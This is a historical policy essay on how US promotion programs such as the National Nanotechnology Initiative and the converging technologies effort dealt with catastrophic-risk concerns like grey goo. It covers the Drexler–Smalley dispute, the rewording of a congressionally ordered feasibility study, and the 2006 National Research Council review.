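# How technology promotion programs have handled catastrophic risk, from nanotechnology to AI

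## The programs, the feared catastrophes and the ways the two met

Technology promotion programs are government programs meant mainly to speed the development or commercial use of a technology. They usually fund research, publish goals and tell the legislature that the technology will bring wealth or security. Several US programs also took on a duty to study how their technology might affect people. The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, funded ethics research alongside DNA sequencing. The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which the Clinton administration launched in 2000, promised similar research. From 2001, some of the same officials promoted "converging technologies" (NBIC), the combination of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Today the US government's testing body for advanced artificial intelligence, the Center for AI Standards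 and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department.

Over the same decades, a few engineers and scientists argued that some of these technologies could cause vast, irreversible harm, up to human extinction. A catastrophic risk framing describes a technology mainly by harms of that size. It fits awkwardly in an office whose job is to speed up the technology's development, and the conflict between the two first became fully public with nanotechnology.

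### How the National Nanotechnology Initiative works

Nanotechnology is, roughly, the control of matter at scales of about 1 to 100 nanometers, a nanometer being a billionth of a meter. In the mid-1990s several US agencies were already paying for research at this scale, and their staff had begun to discuss it informally. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), the first of the periodic reviews that Congress ordered, gives the following history. In September 1998 the agencies turned the talks into a working group under the White House's National Science and Technology Council. Six months later the group proposed an initiative with half a billion dollars for fiscal year 2001. The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) formally began in January 2000. That August a permanent body, the Nanoscale Science, Engineering, and Technology (NSET) Subcommittee, replaced the working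 group, and in January 2001 a small National Nanotechnology Coordination Office opened to serve it. These arrangements had no basis in statute until December 2003, when the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act became law.

The NNI has no budget of its own and funds no research. The subcommittee brings together officials from some twenty departments and agencies to agree on a strategic plan, and the coordination office organizes their meetings, runs workshops and publishes reports. The agencies themselves, such as the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, choose the projects and pay for them. The annual figure reported as the NNI's budget is the total of the agencies' separate requests, added up after each agency has settled its own figure with the White House and Congress. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative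 Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) gives a total of $1.45 billion.

The National Nanotechnology Initiative's purpose is to promote the technology. The National Research Council summarized its mission as expediting the discovery, development and deployment of nanotechnology. The *NNI FY24 Budget Supplement* lists finding policies that "will accelerate deployment" among the subcommittee's tasks. Responsible development is also a goal, listed last of four in the 2004 strategic plan and last of five now.

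Under this structure, nobody at the center can order research on a danger or move money toward it. Agencies do the work where their own missions happen to cover it, and stop when their priorities change. Spending on responsible development was $53.9 million in fiscal 2024. The 2026 request is $15.5 million, a cut of about 71 percent, while the NNI as a whole would be cut by about 36 percent. Part of the drop comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies hazards to workers and whose line in the NNI budget would go from $10.5 million to nothing.

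A danger outside every agency's mission has no obvious funder. In 2000 the Environmental Protection Agency probably came closest to having a reason to worry about machines that might consume the biosphere, but it accounted for $5 million of the $1,054 million planned for the NNI in 2006. So a catastrophic concern could drop out of the NNI without anyone deciding to drop it. This explanation is worth considering alongside the more suspicious ones.

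A duty written into a promotion program's statute ends when the statute does. The 2003 Act contains the NNI's obligations on ethical and environmental concerns. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that in 2023 the President's science advisers recommended that he work with Congress to sunset or substantially revise the Act, arguing that the initiative had succeeded and the field had matured.

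### What Drexler and Joy feared, and what they asked for

Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at MIT, brought the word "nanotechnology" to the public with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He proposed building products by positioning molecules with programmable nanoscale machines called assemblers, an approach that became known as molecular manufacturing. Both its promise and its danger come from the fact that an assembler able to build almost anything could also build another assembler. If every machine made one copy of itself per round, a single assembler would become about 10^30 machines after a hundred rounds. Controlled copying could make bulk manufacturing cheap, but uncontrolled copying by machines that can consume ordinary living matter is the scenario that became known as "grey goo".

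Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle reprint Drexler's warning in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). Drexler imagined artificial "plants" that would crowd out real ones, and omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He wrote that such replicators could be too tough and too quick to stop, "at least if we make no preparation". He asked people to prepare, not to halt. According to a Foresight International review of his book *Engines of Creation*, he reasoned that competition and the hope of benefits drive technology forward and nobody can slow it, so people must get better at foresight in order to steer it. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded as the book appeared, took up that aim.

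Drexler's own view of the danger then changed. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. He said in a news report, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), that runaway replicators were possible under the laws of physics but beyond the tools then available. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, added that he had given up the tiny replicators much earlier, in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), which described desktop-scale factories that he thought simpler and more efficient. Such designs remove the main reason for building a replicator, though somebody might still build one on purpose.

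Bill Joy took a darker view. He was hard to dismiss, as a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and a former co-chair of the President's advisory committee on information technology. In April 2000, three months after the NNI began, *Wired* published his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". *Too Little, Too Late?* (Bennett and Sarewitz 2005), a history of research policy on nanotechnology's social effects, quotes the essay's central claim that robots, engineered organisms and nanoscale robots share the ability to copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," Joy wrote, "but one bot can become many". Drexler had treated self-replication as a problem people could manage, but Bennett and Sarewitz read Joy as thinking it inherently uncontrollable. His remedy was "relinquishment", which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by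 "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

These were very different requests to a program manager. A promotion program can fund preparation, and the managers of a good one might even want to, but it cannot relinquish the technology it promotes and remain a promotion program.

The NNI's promoters had, in a way, prepared readers for Joy's warning. In a 1999 brochure for general readers, the government claimed that nanotechnology would affect society far more than the silicon chip had. The philosopher of science Joachim Schummer (2004) observed in *Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology* that visions of great power, offered to persuade skeptics, can also frighten people who fear that much power. By Bennett and Sarewitz's count, mentions of nanotechnology in the popular press rose from 183 in 1999 to 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. They attribute part of the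 rise to Joy, and also credit the NNI's launch and, more speculatively, universities advertising their research.

Replies to Joy came quickly and differed. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, accepted that self-replication posed a serious challenge, but thought that technological prophets have tunnel vision and overlook how society tempers a technology as it develops. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides rejected the assembler as a workable strategy, and with it any near-term fear of grey goo. Bennett and Sarewitz found that advocates of nanotechnology attacked Joy in two main ways, arguing either that self-replicating nanoscale robots were impossible or that the advance of knowledge was unstoppable and people would have to cope. These arguments are in tension, since the second leaves room for a serious and unavoidable danger that the first rules out.

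### Four things that can happen to a catastrophic concern

When a concern of this kind reaches a promotion program, four outcomes recur. More than one can happen to the same concern.

- *Exclusion* is ruling a risk out of the program's scope, usually by defining the technology or the science so that the risk falls outside it. According to Drexler, the NNI's founders invited no speaker and spent no money on molecular manufacturing.
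- *Substitution* is replacing a catastrophic concern with a nearer and more measurable one under the same heading. When Maynard (2008) reviewed the risks of nanotechnology for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the physical danger he described was what engineered particles might do inside the body and in the environment, and self-replicating machines did not come up.
- *Absorption without authority* is funding work on a risk inside a program without giving it power over what the program does. The Human Genome Project's ethics program had a share of the budget fixed by law and no formal route into decisions about the science.
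- *Separation* is moving responsibility for a risk out of the promoting agency into another body. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had a dual mandate (a legal duty both to promote nuclear power and to guard against its dangers), and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

None of these labels implies failure. People inhale engineered particles, so a program that turns from imaginary machines to these particles may be spending its money well. Separation can leave a risk with a body that has the legal power to act but knows too little about what the laboratories are doing. The labels describe where the responsibility and the money went. Whether the risk was real is a much harder question.

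### Sidelined, or rightly dismissed

When a program stops addressing a risk, outsiders have trouble telling whether the people worried about it lost a bureaucratic fight or competent staff rightly dismissed it. Most alarming predictions about new technologies are wrong, and an agency that funded a study of every one would waste public money.

Grey goo shows how hard it can be to judge whether a feared catastrophe should be dismissed. Chemists like Whitesides dismissed it, and Drexler himself retreated from the machines that had caused the alarm. But the critics may also have had other motives. Bennett and Sarewitz suspected, though they admit they are speculating, that scientists attacked Joy less because of technical objections than because of the conclusion he drew: "Because relinquishment is unthinkable, self-replication must be deemed impossible." Drexler offers a more ordinary motive.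 He says researchers who worked on coatings and particles could not deliver the marvels the public expected, had no intention of releasing swarms of anything, and found it convenient to call both ideas nonsense.

Both accounts may be right about motive, but neither settles whether the danger is physically possible, since people with a strong motive to deny a danger are sometimes right that it does not exist. Outside inquiry has not settled much either. In its review of the risks, the charity evaluator GiveWell called its own understanding of Drexler's concept "highly limited".

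Readers often can't tell whether a claim about catastrophe is true, but they can still judge how people handled it by asking whether anyone examined it, whether the examiner could lose by confirming it, and whether anyone reopened the matter when the evidence changed. Outsiders have reason to rely on a dismissal only if it was careful, though a careful dismissal can turn out to be wrong and a careless one correct.

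To examine an argument, competent people must take it in its best current form and give reasons that others can check, not just state an opinion. Drexler complains that for years his critics refuted a caricature from films and popular fiction and ignored his technical work. He dates the first competent examination to 2006, when a National Research Council committee questioned experts and went through the analysis in *Nanosystems*. Congress had ordered the review, which came twenty years after his 1986 book and six years after the NNI's launch. Drexler is not a neutral source, but the dates are not in dispute.

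Examiners differ in how much they stand to lose from a verdict. An NNI official who confirmed Joy's fears would have been arguing against the official's own program. The National Research Council stands outside the funding agencies and had much less to lose, although the 2003 Act left the NNI's coordination office to arrange the reviews. Drexler had a stake in the opposite verdict, because his reputation rested on molecular manufacturing and would have suffered if he had found the idea empty. In a young field almost everyone who knows enough to judge will have some interest in the answer, so it would be unreasonable to demand an examiner with none. A larger stake is a reason to discount a verdict more heavily, but not to reverse it.

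Reopening the question matters because dismissals of this kind tend to rest on the state of the tools. Whitesides, as Schummer quotes him, limited his reassurance to "the foreseeable future". He added that robust self-replicating structures, if they ever emerged, would probably be chemical systems as complex as primitive bacteria and would call for careful assessment. This is better than a flat denial because later readers know what to watch for. By 2006 Drexler was pointing to changes in the tools, including designed proteins and folded DNA structures of a million atoms. It is debatable whether those changes justify a second look at replicators, and an agency does nothing wrong by leaving a question closed when the evidence hasn't changed. The NNI could raise the question in its regular outside reviews, which still take place. The National Science and Technology Council describes the latest,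 from 2025, as an evaluation of instruments, staff and facilities.

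## How the definition of nanotechnology excluded its most feared form

By the time a National Research Council committee took up Drexler's ideas in 2005, most researchers used "nanotechnology" to mean something other than what he had meant. The two meanings lead people to worry about quite different dangers.

In a 2003 open letter, included in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), Drexler wrote that he had introduced the word "nanotechnology" in the mid-1980s for abilities that would depend on molecular assemblers, devices that guide chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules in exact positions. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had already used the word in 1974 for extremely precise machining. Under Drexler's definition, nanotechnology carries the danger of grey goo, which Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, prefers to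 call "global ecophagy". Drexler was also concerned about national security, since a country with molecular assemblers could outproduce its rivals in almost anything, including weapons.

The officials who ran the NNI defined the field by its scale of 1 to 100 nanometers and by the new properties that surface and quantum effects give materials at that scale. This definition covers some sunscreens, computer chips and stain-resistant trousers. The typical product is a tiny particle or fine structure, and the obvious worry is that it might be poisonous. The House Committee on Science's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), a report on the bill of that name, singled out the concern that nanoparticles may easily enter living systems, with possibly toxic results.

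The size definition was not enough on its own to exclude assemblers, since a working assembler would be a nanoscale device with very novel properties. Congress used even looser wording. The House bill covered science and engineering "aimed at creating materials, devices, and systems at the atomic and ...", and the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which became law that December, includes manufacturing at those levels in its definition.

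In *Nanotechnology*, Drexler (2004) writes that a vastly broadened definition let specialists from many fields attach the prestige of his vision to unrelated research, and that the leaders of the resulting funding coalition then tried to narrow the definition again to exclude the vision itself. His account is partisan, but the definition did broaden. Once it covered coatings, catalysts and transistors, assemblers became one speculative idea in a very large field, and a program manager could ignore them without denying anything.

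Drexler's larger claim is that this vision, which he credits to a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman, launched the worldwide race in nanotechnology. If he is right, the newcomers took something that belonged to others, but the evidence is thin. Toumey (2005), in *Apostolic Succession*, found only seven citations of the talk in scientific journals during the 1960s and 1970s. He also wrote to scientists behind the microscopes that first let people see and move single atoms, and they said the talk had not influenced their work. These researchers had as much right as Drexler to name what they did. However, at least one leading figure came to the field through Drexler and later became his fiercest critic.

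### The dispute with Richard Smalley

Richard Smalley was a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. He read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in 1991, said it had started his own journey in nanotechnology, and, according to Toumey, gave copies of Drexler's books to decision-makers at Rice. He also campaigned for a national research program for a decade. In September 2001 he published *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* in *Scientific American*, where he answered "never" to the question of how soon Drexler's robots would arrive. George Whitesides's *The Once and Future Nanomachine* (2001), in the same issue, argued that biology already outdoes the futurists' designs. Finney (2001), who posted excerpts of Smalley's article to a mailing list, thought it held little new for people who knew Smalley's criticisms.

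Smalley argued that a robot placing an atom at a chosen spot would have to control every nearby atom too, because the bonds there depend on the exact position of each one. The robot would need a separate arm for each atom, all working in a space about one nanometer on a side. The arms are themselves made of atoms and cannot shrink below a certain size, so they would not all fit. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem is that the atom will tend to bond to the arm carrying it, so the robot often cannot release it in the right place. He concluded that self-replicating mechanical robots of this scale "are simply not possible in our world".

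The premises don't support so broad a conclusion. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that both objections concern mechanosynthesis (chemistry done by mechanically positioning the reacting parts), not self-replication. Bacteria, for example, copy themselves without mechanical fingers.

Drexler replied in his 2003 open letter that he had never proposed fingers that handle single atoms. He wrote that assemblers would position whole reactive molecules and, like enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-building machines), would not need such fingers. He accused Smalley of attacking a straw man and asked him to endorse an independent scientific review.

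Smalley agreed that a device with enzyme-like tools could do precise chemistry, but asked where the enzymes would come from, how the robot would detect a damaged one, and what it could make with them. The enzymes he knew of work in water, and he argued that nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon, steel, or aluminum. A water-based assembler could therefore build little beyond what he called "the meat and bone of biology". Smalley wrote that if Drexler had in mind some enzyme-like chemistry without water, it had eluded chemists for centuries, and he asked to hear about it.

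Drexler answered that his factories would use computers, conveyors and positioning devices of various sizes, with no enzymes or swarms of roaming robots. In ordinary chemistry, molecules wander in a liquid until they meet, often in the wrong way. In Drexler's version, a machine would bring two chosen molecules together at a chosen angle and keep them away from everything else, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. The machine would not need fingers to hold the atoms inside each molecule, because they stay bonded to their neighbors. Other chemical groups next to the reaction site could do what water does around an enzyme. He calculated that such steps could run millions of times a second with the reliability of digital switches, and cited *Nanosystems* for the analysis.

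Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, but mostly not the one you want, because the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions and a simple push cannot steer them along it. He suspected that the reactions that would work reliably made "a very, very short list". He also told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had just read thirty essays by Houston-area students. Nearly half the students assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried.

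Drexler and Smalley mainly disagreed about how many reactions work under purely mechanical control, outside water, and with how few errors. Neither man knew. Drexler had calculations but had not demonstrated a machine that worked this way. Smalley had good reason, as a chemist, to think molecules are hard to control, but he had no proof that such a machine was impossible. He ended by treating Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a silent admission of defeat, which it was not. Researchers had already used the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope, an instrument that can image and move single atoms, to drive every step of a simple organic reaction, but these experiments were slow, difficult and very far from factory production.

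The exchange settled less about whether grey goo is possible than either side supposed. Smalley's limit to water-based chemistry would rule out most of the industrial uses Drexler hoped for, but not a replicator that eats living matter, because it would need to make only the materials found in living matter. Smalley thought a water-based robot would have many vulnerabilities. That seems likely, but bacteria also have many vulnerabilities and still live almost everywhere.

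### From "molecular manufacturing" to "molecular self-assembly"

While Drexler and Smalley were exchanging letters, Congress came close to ordering the review Drexler wanted. On May 1, 2003, the House Committee on Science adopted by voice vote an amendment from Representative David Wu, an Oregon Democrat, that added a study of molecular manufacturing to the program's outside reviews. The reviewers were to examine the state of the technology, identify the main scientific and technical barriers, review relevant research, and reach a consensus, as far as possible, on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If it was, they were to estimate when it might be possible on a commercial scale and recommend a research agenda to achieve it.

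The Senate passed the final bill, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, on November 18, and the House passed it two days later, according to its legislative history. The final bill ordered a different study. The National Research Council's *Statement of Task* reprints the order, which called for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible as a way to make materials and devices at the molecular scale. Much of the wording is the same as in Wu's clause. Somebody seems to have started from the House text, inserted "molecular self-assembly" and removed the list of tasks, which covered barriers, a timetable and a research agenda.

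The insertion changed the question completely. In self-assembly, molecules jostle in a fluid until they settle into a stable pattern, as water does when it freezes. Nobody doubted that this works, and the newsletter *TNT Weekly* compared the new study to one on the feasibility of sharpening a stick with a sharp knife. Yet some members of Congress were apparently still thinking of Drexler's version. Adam Keiper, the editor of *The New Atlantis*, reported that on the day the House passed the bill, Representative Michael Burgess, a Texas Republican, spoke of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication".

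Suspicion fell on the NanoBusiness Alliance, the trade group for nanotechnology companies. The best evidence comes from its executive vice president, Nathan Tinker, who told the journalist Howard Lovy that Alliance leaders had spoken that fall to the staff of Senator John McCain, chair of the committee handling the Senate bill. According to Tinker, they called the House study troublesome, citing its references to molecular manufacturing and self-replicating machines. They said the government should concentrate on areas with fairly demonstrable market potential in the next 15 years or so and a "better return on investment". *Molecular Nanotechnology* (Rawstern, 2003) collects Lovy's account and many reactions to the law.

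Mark Modzelewski, the head of the Alliance, ridiculed the idea that "some devious cabal" had removed the study, but he did not disown the result. In a *U.S. News* interview quoted in Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, he said that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". He said the new study might touch on molecular manufacturing, but he doubted it, "knowing the parties influencing the study".

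Tinker's account is good evidence that the Alliance asked for the change, since he had no obvious reason to invent a meeting that embarrassed his own organization. It is weaker evidence that the request caused the change, because lobbyists like to seem influential, and neither Rawstern nor Keiper quotes anyone from McCain's office. The text of the law also complicates the story, because the Alliance had complained about self-replicating machines too, and those words survived in a neighboring clause on responsible development. Whoever edited the bill kept a question about how to govern such machines but removed the one about whether anyone could build them.

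A trade group may fairly argue that public money should go where products are likely, and a study that ended in a research agenda could have led to requests for funding. But a 15-year market horizon is a poor reason not to find out whether an idea is feasible, because it would rule out asking about any danger more than a few product cycles away.

### What the 2006 committee did with its question

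The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) explains that after a workshop of experts in February 2005, the committee decided to go beyond its narrow assignment and also consider whether people could manufacture complex systems of many components with molecular precision. Chris Phoenix, Drexler's co-author, followed the meeting and came away expecting a fair hearing, according to the Foresight Institute's *National Academy meeting on molecular manufacturing*.

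The committee quickly answered Congress's question. Self-assembly was feasible for materials and for devices, since manufacturers already used it to make membranes and simple medical sensors. The committee then used the limits of self-assembly to reach the harder question. Simple self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes, so even a tiny chance of error at each joint adds up as the number of parts grows. If one joint in a million goes wrong, an object with a million joints will come out perfect about 37 percent of the time, and an object with ten million about once in 22,000 tries. Building something really complex therefore takes more than self-assembly, such as sorting out faulty parts along the way or physically restricting how the parts can move.

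The committee looked at technologies that might supply the extra control. It saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning surfaces atom by atom, and noted that chipmakers would reach atomic scale in about forty years if they kept halving their smallest features every five years. In biology, engineers had already added a chemical switch to a natural molecular motor, using zinc to stop it and removing the zinc to restart it.

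The committee was cautious about Drexler's own proposal but did not dismiss it. Large-scale manufacturing by positioned chemistry would require a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency. Drexler had offered technical arguments that all three were attainable, and the committee said his arguments used accepted scientific knowledge. But it found that experiments on the key concepts were lacking. Nobody could yet build the tools needed to make the structures, and a computer model could show that a structure would be stable but not how to make it. The committee compared the work both to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, which was later achieved, and to studies of space elevators, which have not been built. It concluded that the achievable range of reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiencies "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

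Wu's clause had asked for a consensus on feasibility and a timetable. The committee provided neither, and given the evidence it was probably right not to. It partly addressed the barriers and the research agenda, so less was lost through the edited wording than Drexler's allies had feared. Its advice on experiments was general. It wanted researchers to identify promising directions that biochemists were not already pursuing, choose a few basic experimental steps critical to the long-term goal, and outline "proof-of-principle" studies that would be immediately valuable if they succeeded. It recommended funding investigators who could produce demonstrations linked to the abstract models, but it did not specify a reaction to try, an amount of money, or an agency to take responsibility.

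In January 2010 Keiper wrote, in an article he excerpted in The New Atlantis, that no federal nanotechnology money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, "not even toward the basic exploratory experiments" that the committee had called for. This slightly overstates the case. The British physicist Richard Jones replied that many groups had worked on chemistry with scanning tunneling microscopes, some no doubt with NNI money, and had found it harder and less useful than people expected. The Department of Energy later supported some projects under the heading "atomically precise manufacturing". But no agency set up a program to answer the question the committee had left open, and under the NNI's structure nobody at the center could have ordered one.

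### Fear for funding, or scientific judgment?

Drexler attributes all this to fear. In his 2004 article, he wrote that the leaders of nanoscale research misunderstood his vision, distrusted its promise, and worried that public concern about its dangers would interfere with their funding. The alternative explanation is that competent scientists found the idea implausible and declined to fund it.

Baum reported that Smalley feared speculation about the dangers threatened public support for the field. Drexler's letter quotes Smalley saying that people should not let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare them away and that the NNI should go forward. The Alliance's approach to McCain's staff is consistent with that fear. Glenn Harlan Reynolds, a law professor who sympathized with Drexler, thought that the business side found advanced nanotechnology "spooky" and feared that talk of it would hurt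 sales. He considered this bad public relations rather than anything sinister.

The best case for scientific judgment comes from people with less at stake in Washington, such as Jones, who set it out in *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative* on his blog Soft Machines. Drexler's early work was inspired by biology, but his later designs were scaled-down mechanical engineering, with tiny cogs and gears. Jones argued that physics in water at the nanoscale differs so much from physics at human scale that a cell's machines work on quite different principles from a factory's, so it is a mistake to reason from ribosomes to miniature factories. He was not hostile to ambitious nanotechnology, and in 2010 he thought that he and Drexler hardly differed about which research directions were interesting.

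Jones also estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the United States. If fear for the NNI's budget were the main reason that nobody built molecular machinery, researchers in China, Japan, Korea and Europe should have pursued it, but they mostly worked on other things. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* raised a similar doubt. Philip Moriarty had found money in Britain for experiments on the subject, while prominent American advocates went on publishing theoretical calculations. Other governments may have followed American research trends, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it suggests that laboratories avoided the work largely because it was very hard and its benefits were distant.

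Scientific doubt about assemblers does not explain the change to the study. As Keiper pointed out at the time, a scientist who is sure that an idea is wrong has little to lose from a review and could gain a public refutation. There was also no scientific consensus that assemblers were impossible. According to the 2006 committee, most nanoscale scientists and engineers thought it was too early to predict what such systems could ultimately do. Scientific judgment would have supported giving assemblers a low funding priority, but not removing them from a feasibility study. Fear for the field's reputation and funding better explains their removal.

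Drexler was not asking the program to slow down. He told Smalley that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would be "equivalent to unilateral disarmament". The NNI's grandest promise and its worst danger both came from this technology, so excluding it meant giving up the promise too. The program's backers judged that they could do without both, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone was simply hiding a hazard.

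### What was left of the danger

Shortly after the law passed, in the 2004 paper that did away with self-replicating machines, Drexler and Phoenix argued that a molecular factory need not be able to move about, feed on natural resources or mutate. It would depend on prepared chemicals and outside instructions. Factories could still multiply fast, because one could make the parts for another, but a factory would stop without its supplies. An accident would therefore not produce grey goo. Someone would have to design a runaway replicator on purpose, which would be very difficult and bring little benefit.

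The remaining risk is deliberate misuse. The two thought weapons were the more serious problem because they would be easier to build and more likely to attract money. Drexler complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that talk of runaway machines had diverted attention from strategic competition between countries. The NNI's definition by size excluded that worry just as completely, since an arms race in manufacturing isn't a property of small particles.

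After the definition of "nanotechnology" excluded their idea, Drexler and his allies called it "molecular manufacturing" and later "atomically precise manufacturing". Foresight Institute's *A bird's-eye view of half a century of nanotechnology* describes a 2007 technology roadmap for atomically precise manufacturing and Drexler's 2013 book on the subject, *Radical Abundance*. As of late 2026, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler or a desktop molecular factory. The biological route that the 2006 committee found promising has advanced much faster, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. Smalley's chemistry question was unanswered when he died in 2005 and remains so. The US Code, which govinfo publishes, still provides for only a "one-time study" of self-assembly.

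Worry about a replicator that could overrun the living world has meanwhile returned, this time in biology. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror images of natural molecules. Immune systems and predators might fail to recognize them, and the scientists recommended that nobody create them without compelling evidence of safety. Such an organism would rely on biological chemistry in water, so none of Smalley's objections would apply to it.

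## How the converging technologies effort turned radical futures into promises

When the NNI's backers dropped molecular manufacturing, they gave up its promised benefits along with its dangers. Two National Science Foundation officials took a different approach to similarly radical changes. Mihail Roco, an engineer who co-chaired the NNI's coordinating subcommittee, and William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist of religion, readily discussed brain implants, redesigned bodies and humanlike robots, and presented them as benefits that research money could bring.

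### A program that grew out of a study of implications

In September 2000, five months after *Wired* published Joy's essay, the Foundation held its first conference on the societal implications of nanotechnology. Bainbridge and Roco (2006), in *Progress in convergence*, traced the idea of converging technologies to that meeting. The idea became the basis for a second promotion program, larger than the one for nanotechnology.

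"Societal implications" meant different things to different people. Schummer found that scientists mostly used the phrase for future applications of their own research, the grandest being an industrial revolution. They had a practical reason to do so, because funders judged a project's importance by such implications. When the White House announced the NNI, it promised "Ethical, Legal, Societal Implications and Workforce Education and Training efforts" together, as a way to produce the skilled workers that rapid progress would need. According to Schummer, the only scientists who used the phrase to mean harm were a small but growing group of toxicologists and environmental researchers.

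The National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department then sponsored a workshop on December 3 and 4, 2001. Roco and Bainbridge edited the resulting report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002). The report argued that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science were becoming one field, because all living and artificial systems have structures at the nanoscale and the same tools would soon work on all of them. It covered human thinking and communication, health and physical abilities, how groups work, national security, and the unification of science and education. It recommended that the government make converging technologies for human performance a national research priority, and proposed a "Human Cognome Project", modeled on the Human Genome Project, to work out the structure and functions of the mind.

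The government never adopted the main recommendation, and no president launched a converging technologies initiative modeled on the NNI, with participating agencies and an annual budget. The conferences and books did receive funding. For example, a National Science Foundation grant paid part of the cost of publishing the *NBIC3 report*, which opens with chapters by Bainbridge and Roco and carries the usual notice that its opinions are not necessarily those of the authors' employers. The sponsors could therefore support the visions without committing to any of them.

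In 2013 Roco, Bainbridge and two co-editors published *Convergence of Knowledge, Technology and Society*, which extended the idea to cover nearly all of science and its uses. One of the co-editors was George Whitesides, the chemist who had rejected Drexler's assembler. The National Science Foundation made convergence one of its ten "Big Ideas" for investment in 2016, but by then the term meant close cooperation between disciplines on a shared problem and did not include the improved humans envisioned in 2002.

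### How dangers entered the 2002 report

Roco and Bainbridge's overview lists twenty gains that the participants thought possible within ten to twenty years. Fast links between brains and machines would change factory work, control cars, "ensure military superiority" and make new sports and art forms possible. Control over the genetics of people, animals and crops would "greatly benefit human welfare", and "widespread consensus about ethical, legal, and moral issues" would emerge in the process. Nordmann (2004), in *Converging Technologies*, reprinted part of the list, with two other excerpts from the American report, to start a similar discussion in Europe.

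In the item on genetics, Roco and Bainbridge expected the redesign of human genes to go ahead and agreement about it to form along the way. They did not allow for the possibility that people would agree to reject it. Someone with Joy's worries would want society to decide whether to do the work before anyone started.

According to another passage that Nordmann reprinted, old customs and ethics would persist in some areas of life, but "wholly new ethical principles" might govern others, such as brain implants, the role of robots and "the ambiguity of death". This forecast is as radical as Joy's, and it may be accurate, since moral opinion did change after earlier inventions. It is also a convenient reply to critics, because it implies that objections based on today's ethics will probably disappear with time.

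The third excerpt describes a new sense, the "Giant UpLoad Process" or GULP, that would let a person take in a whole book at once and reason with its contents. The contributor admitted that work on new sensory organs was at a very early stage, but considered the retinal implant and the cochlear implant, which gives some hearing to deaf people, promising directions. These devices are very far from a sense for taking in whole books, because a cochlear implant passes simple signals to a nerve whose normal function scientists understand fairly well, and nobody in 2002 knew how a brain stores a book.

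The twenty gains also touch on loss of control and misuse, though never as open questions, and they don't mention extinction. According to one item, robots and software agents would be far more useful to people because they would run on principles "compatible with human goals, awareness, and personality". Joy and others feared that nobody could solve this problem, but Roco and Bainbridge put the solution in a subordinate clause and don't explain how engineers would achieve it. Misuse comes up as something that enemies do. The item on national security promises better defenses against biological, chemical and nuclear attack, alongside unmanned combat vehicles and better equipment for soldiers. In that item, hostile uses of technology are a reason to develop more of it.

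Individual contributors were sometimes more candid. Warren Robinett, a software designer known for the early video game *Adventure*, wrote an essay on what would follow if scientists fully understood the brain. He conceded near the start that scientific advances don't always make life better, then described possibilities that included better senses and memory, instant learning and moving a mind into new hardware. He had no duty to dwell on the risks in an essay about possibilities. But a mind that can move into new hardware can presumably also be copied, and unlimited copying was the property that had frightened Joy.

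Other scientists of the time welcomed equally drastic prospects. Schummer quotes Mark Reed and James Tour, two pioneers of single-molecule electronics, who asked in 2000 whether people might someday make artificial brains equal or superior to their own. They thought this would take a long time and might prove impossible, but they hoped to find "wondrous things" along the way, perhaps including the circuitry "that will give rise to our intellectual successor". Joy had drawn on research of this kind for his warning, and he roughly agreed with Reed and Tour about what might be coming.

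Roco and Bainbridge kept the most dramatic prospects in full view but presented them as promises, whereas the officials who defined nanotechnology by size excluded assemblers from their program altogether.

They need not have been hiding anything, because the format of such workshops tends to draw out benefits rather than dangers. In 2003 and 2004 the NNI's subcommittee held a series of workshops to plan its research. It asked the experts at each one for visionary goals ten or more years away and for the scientific and technical barriers to reaching them. People who answer that question honestly will list benefits, and will mention a danger only as an obstacle, such as public resistance, or as a side effect to manage.

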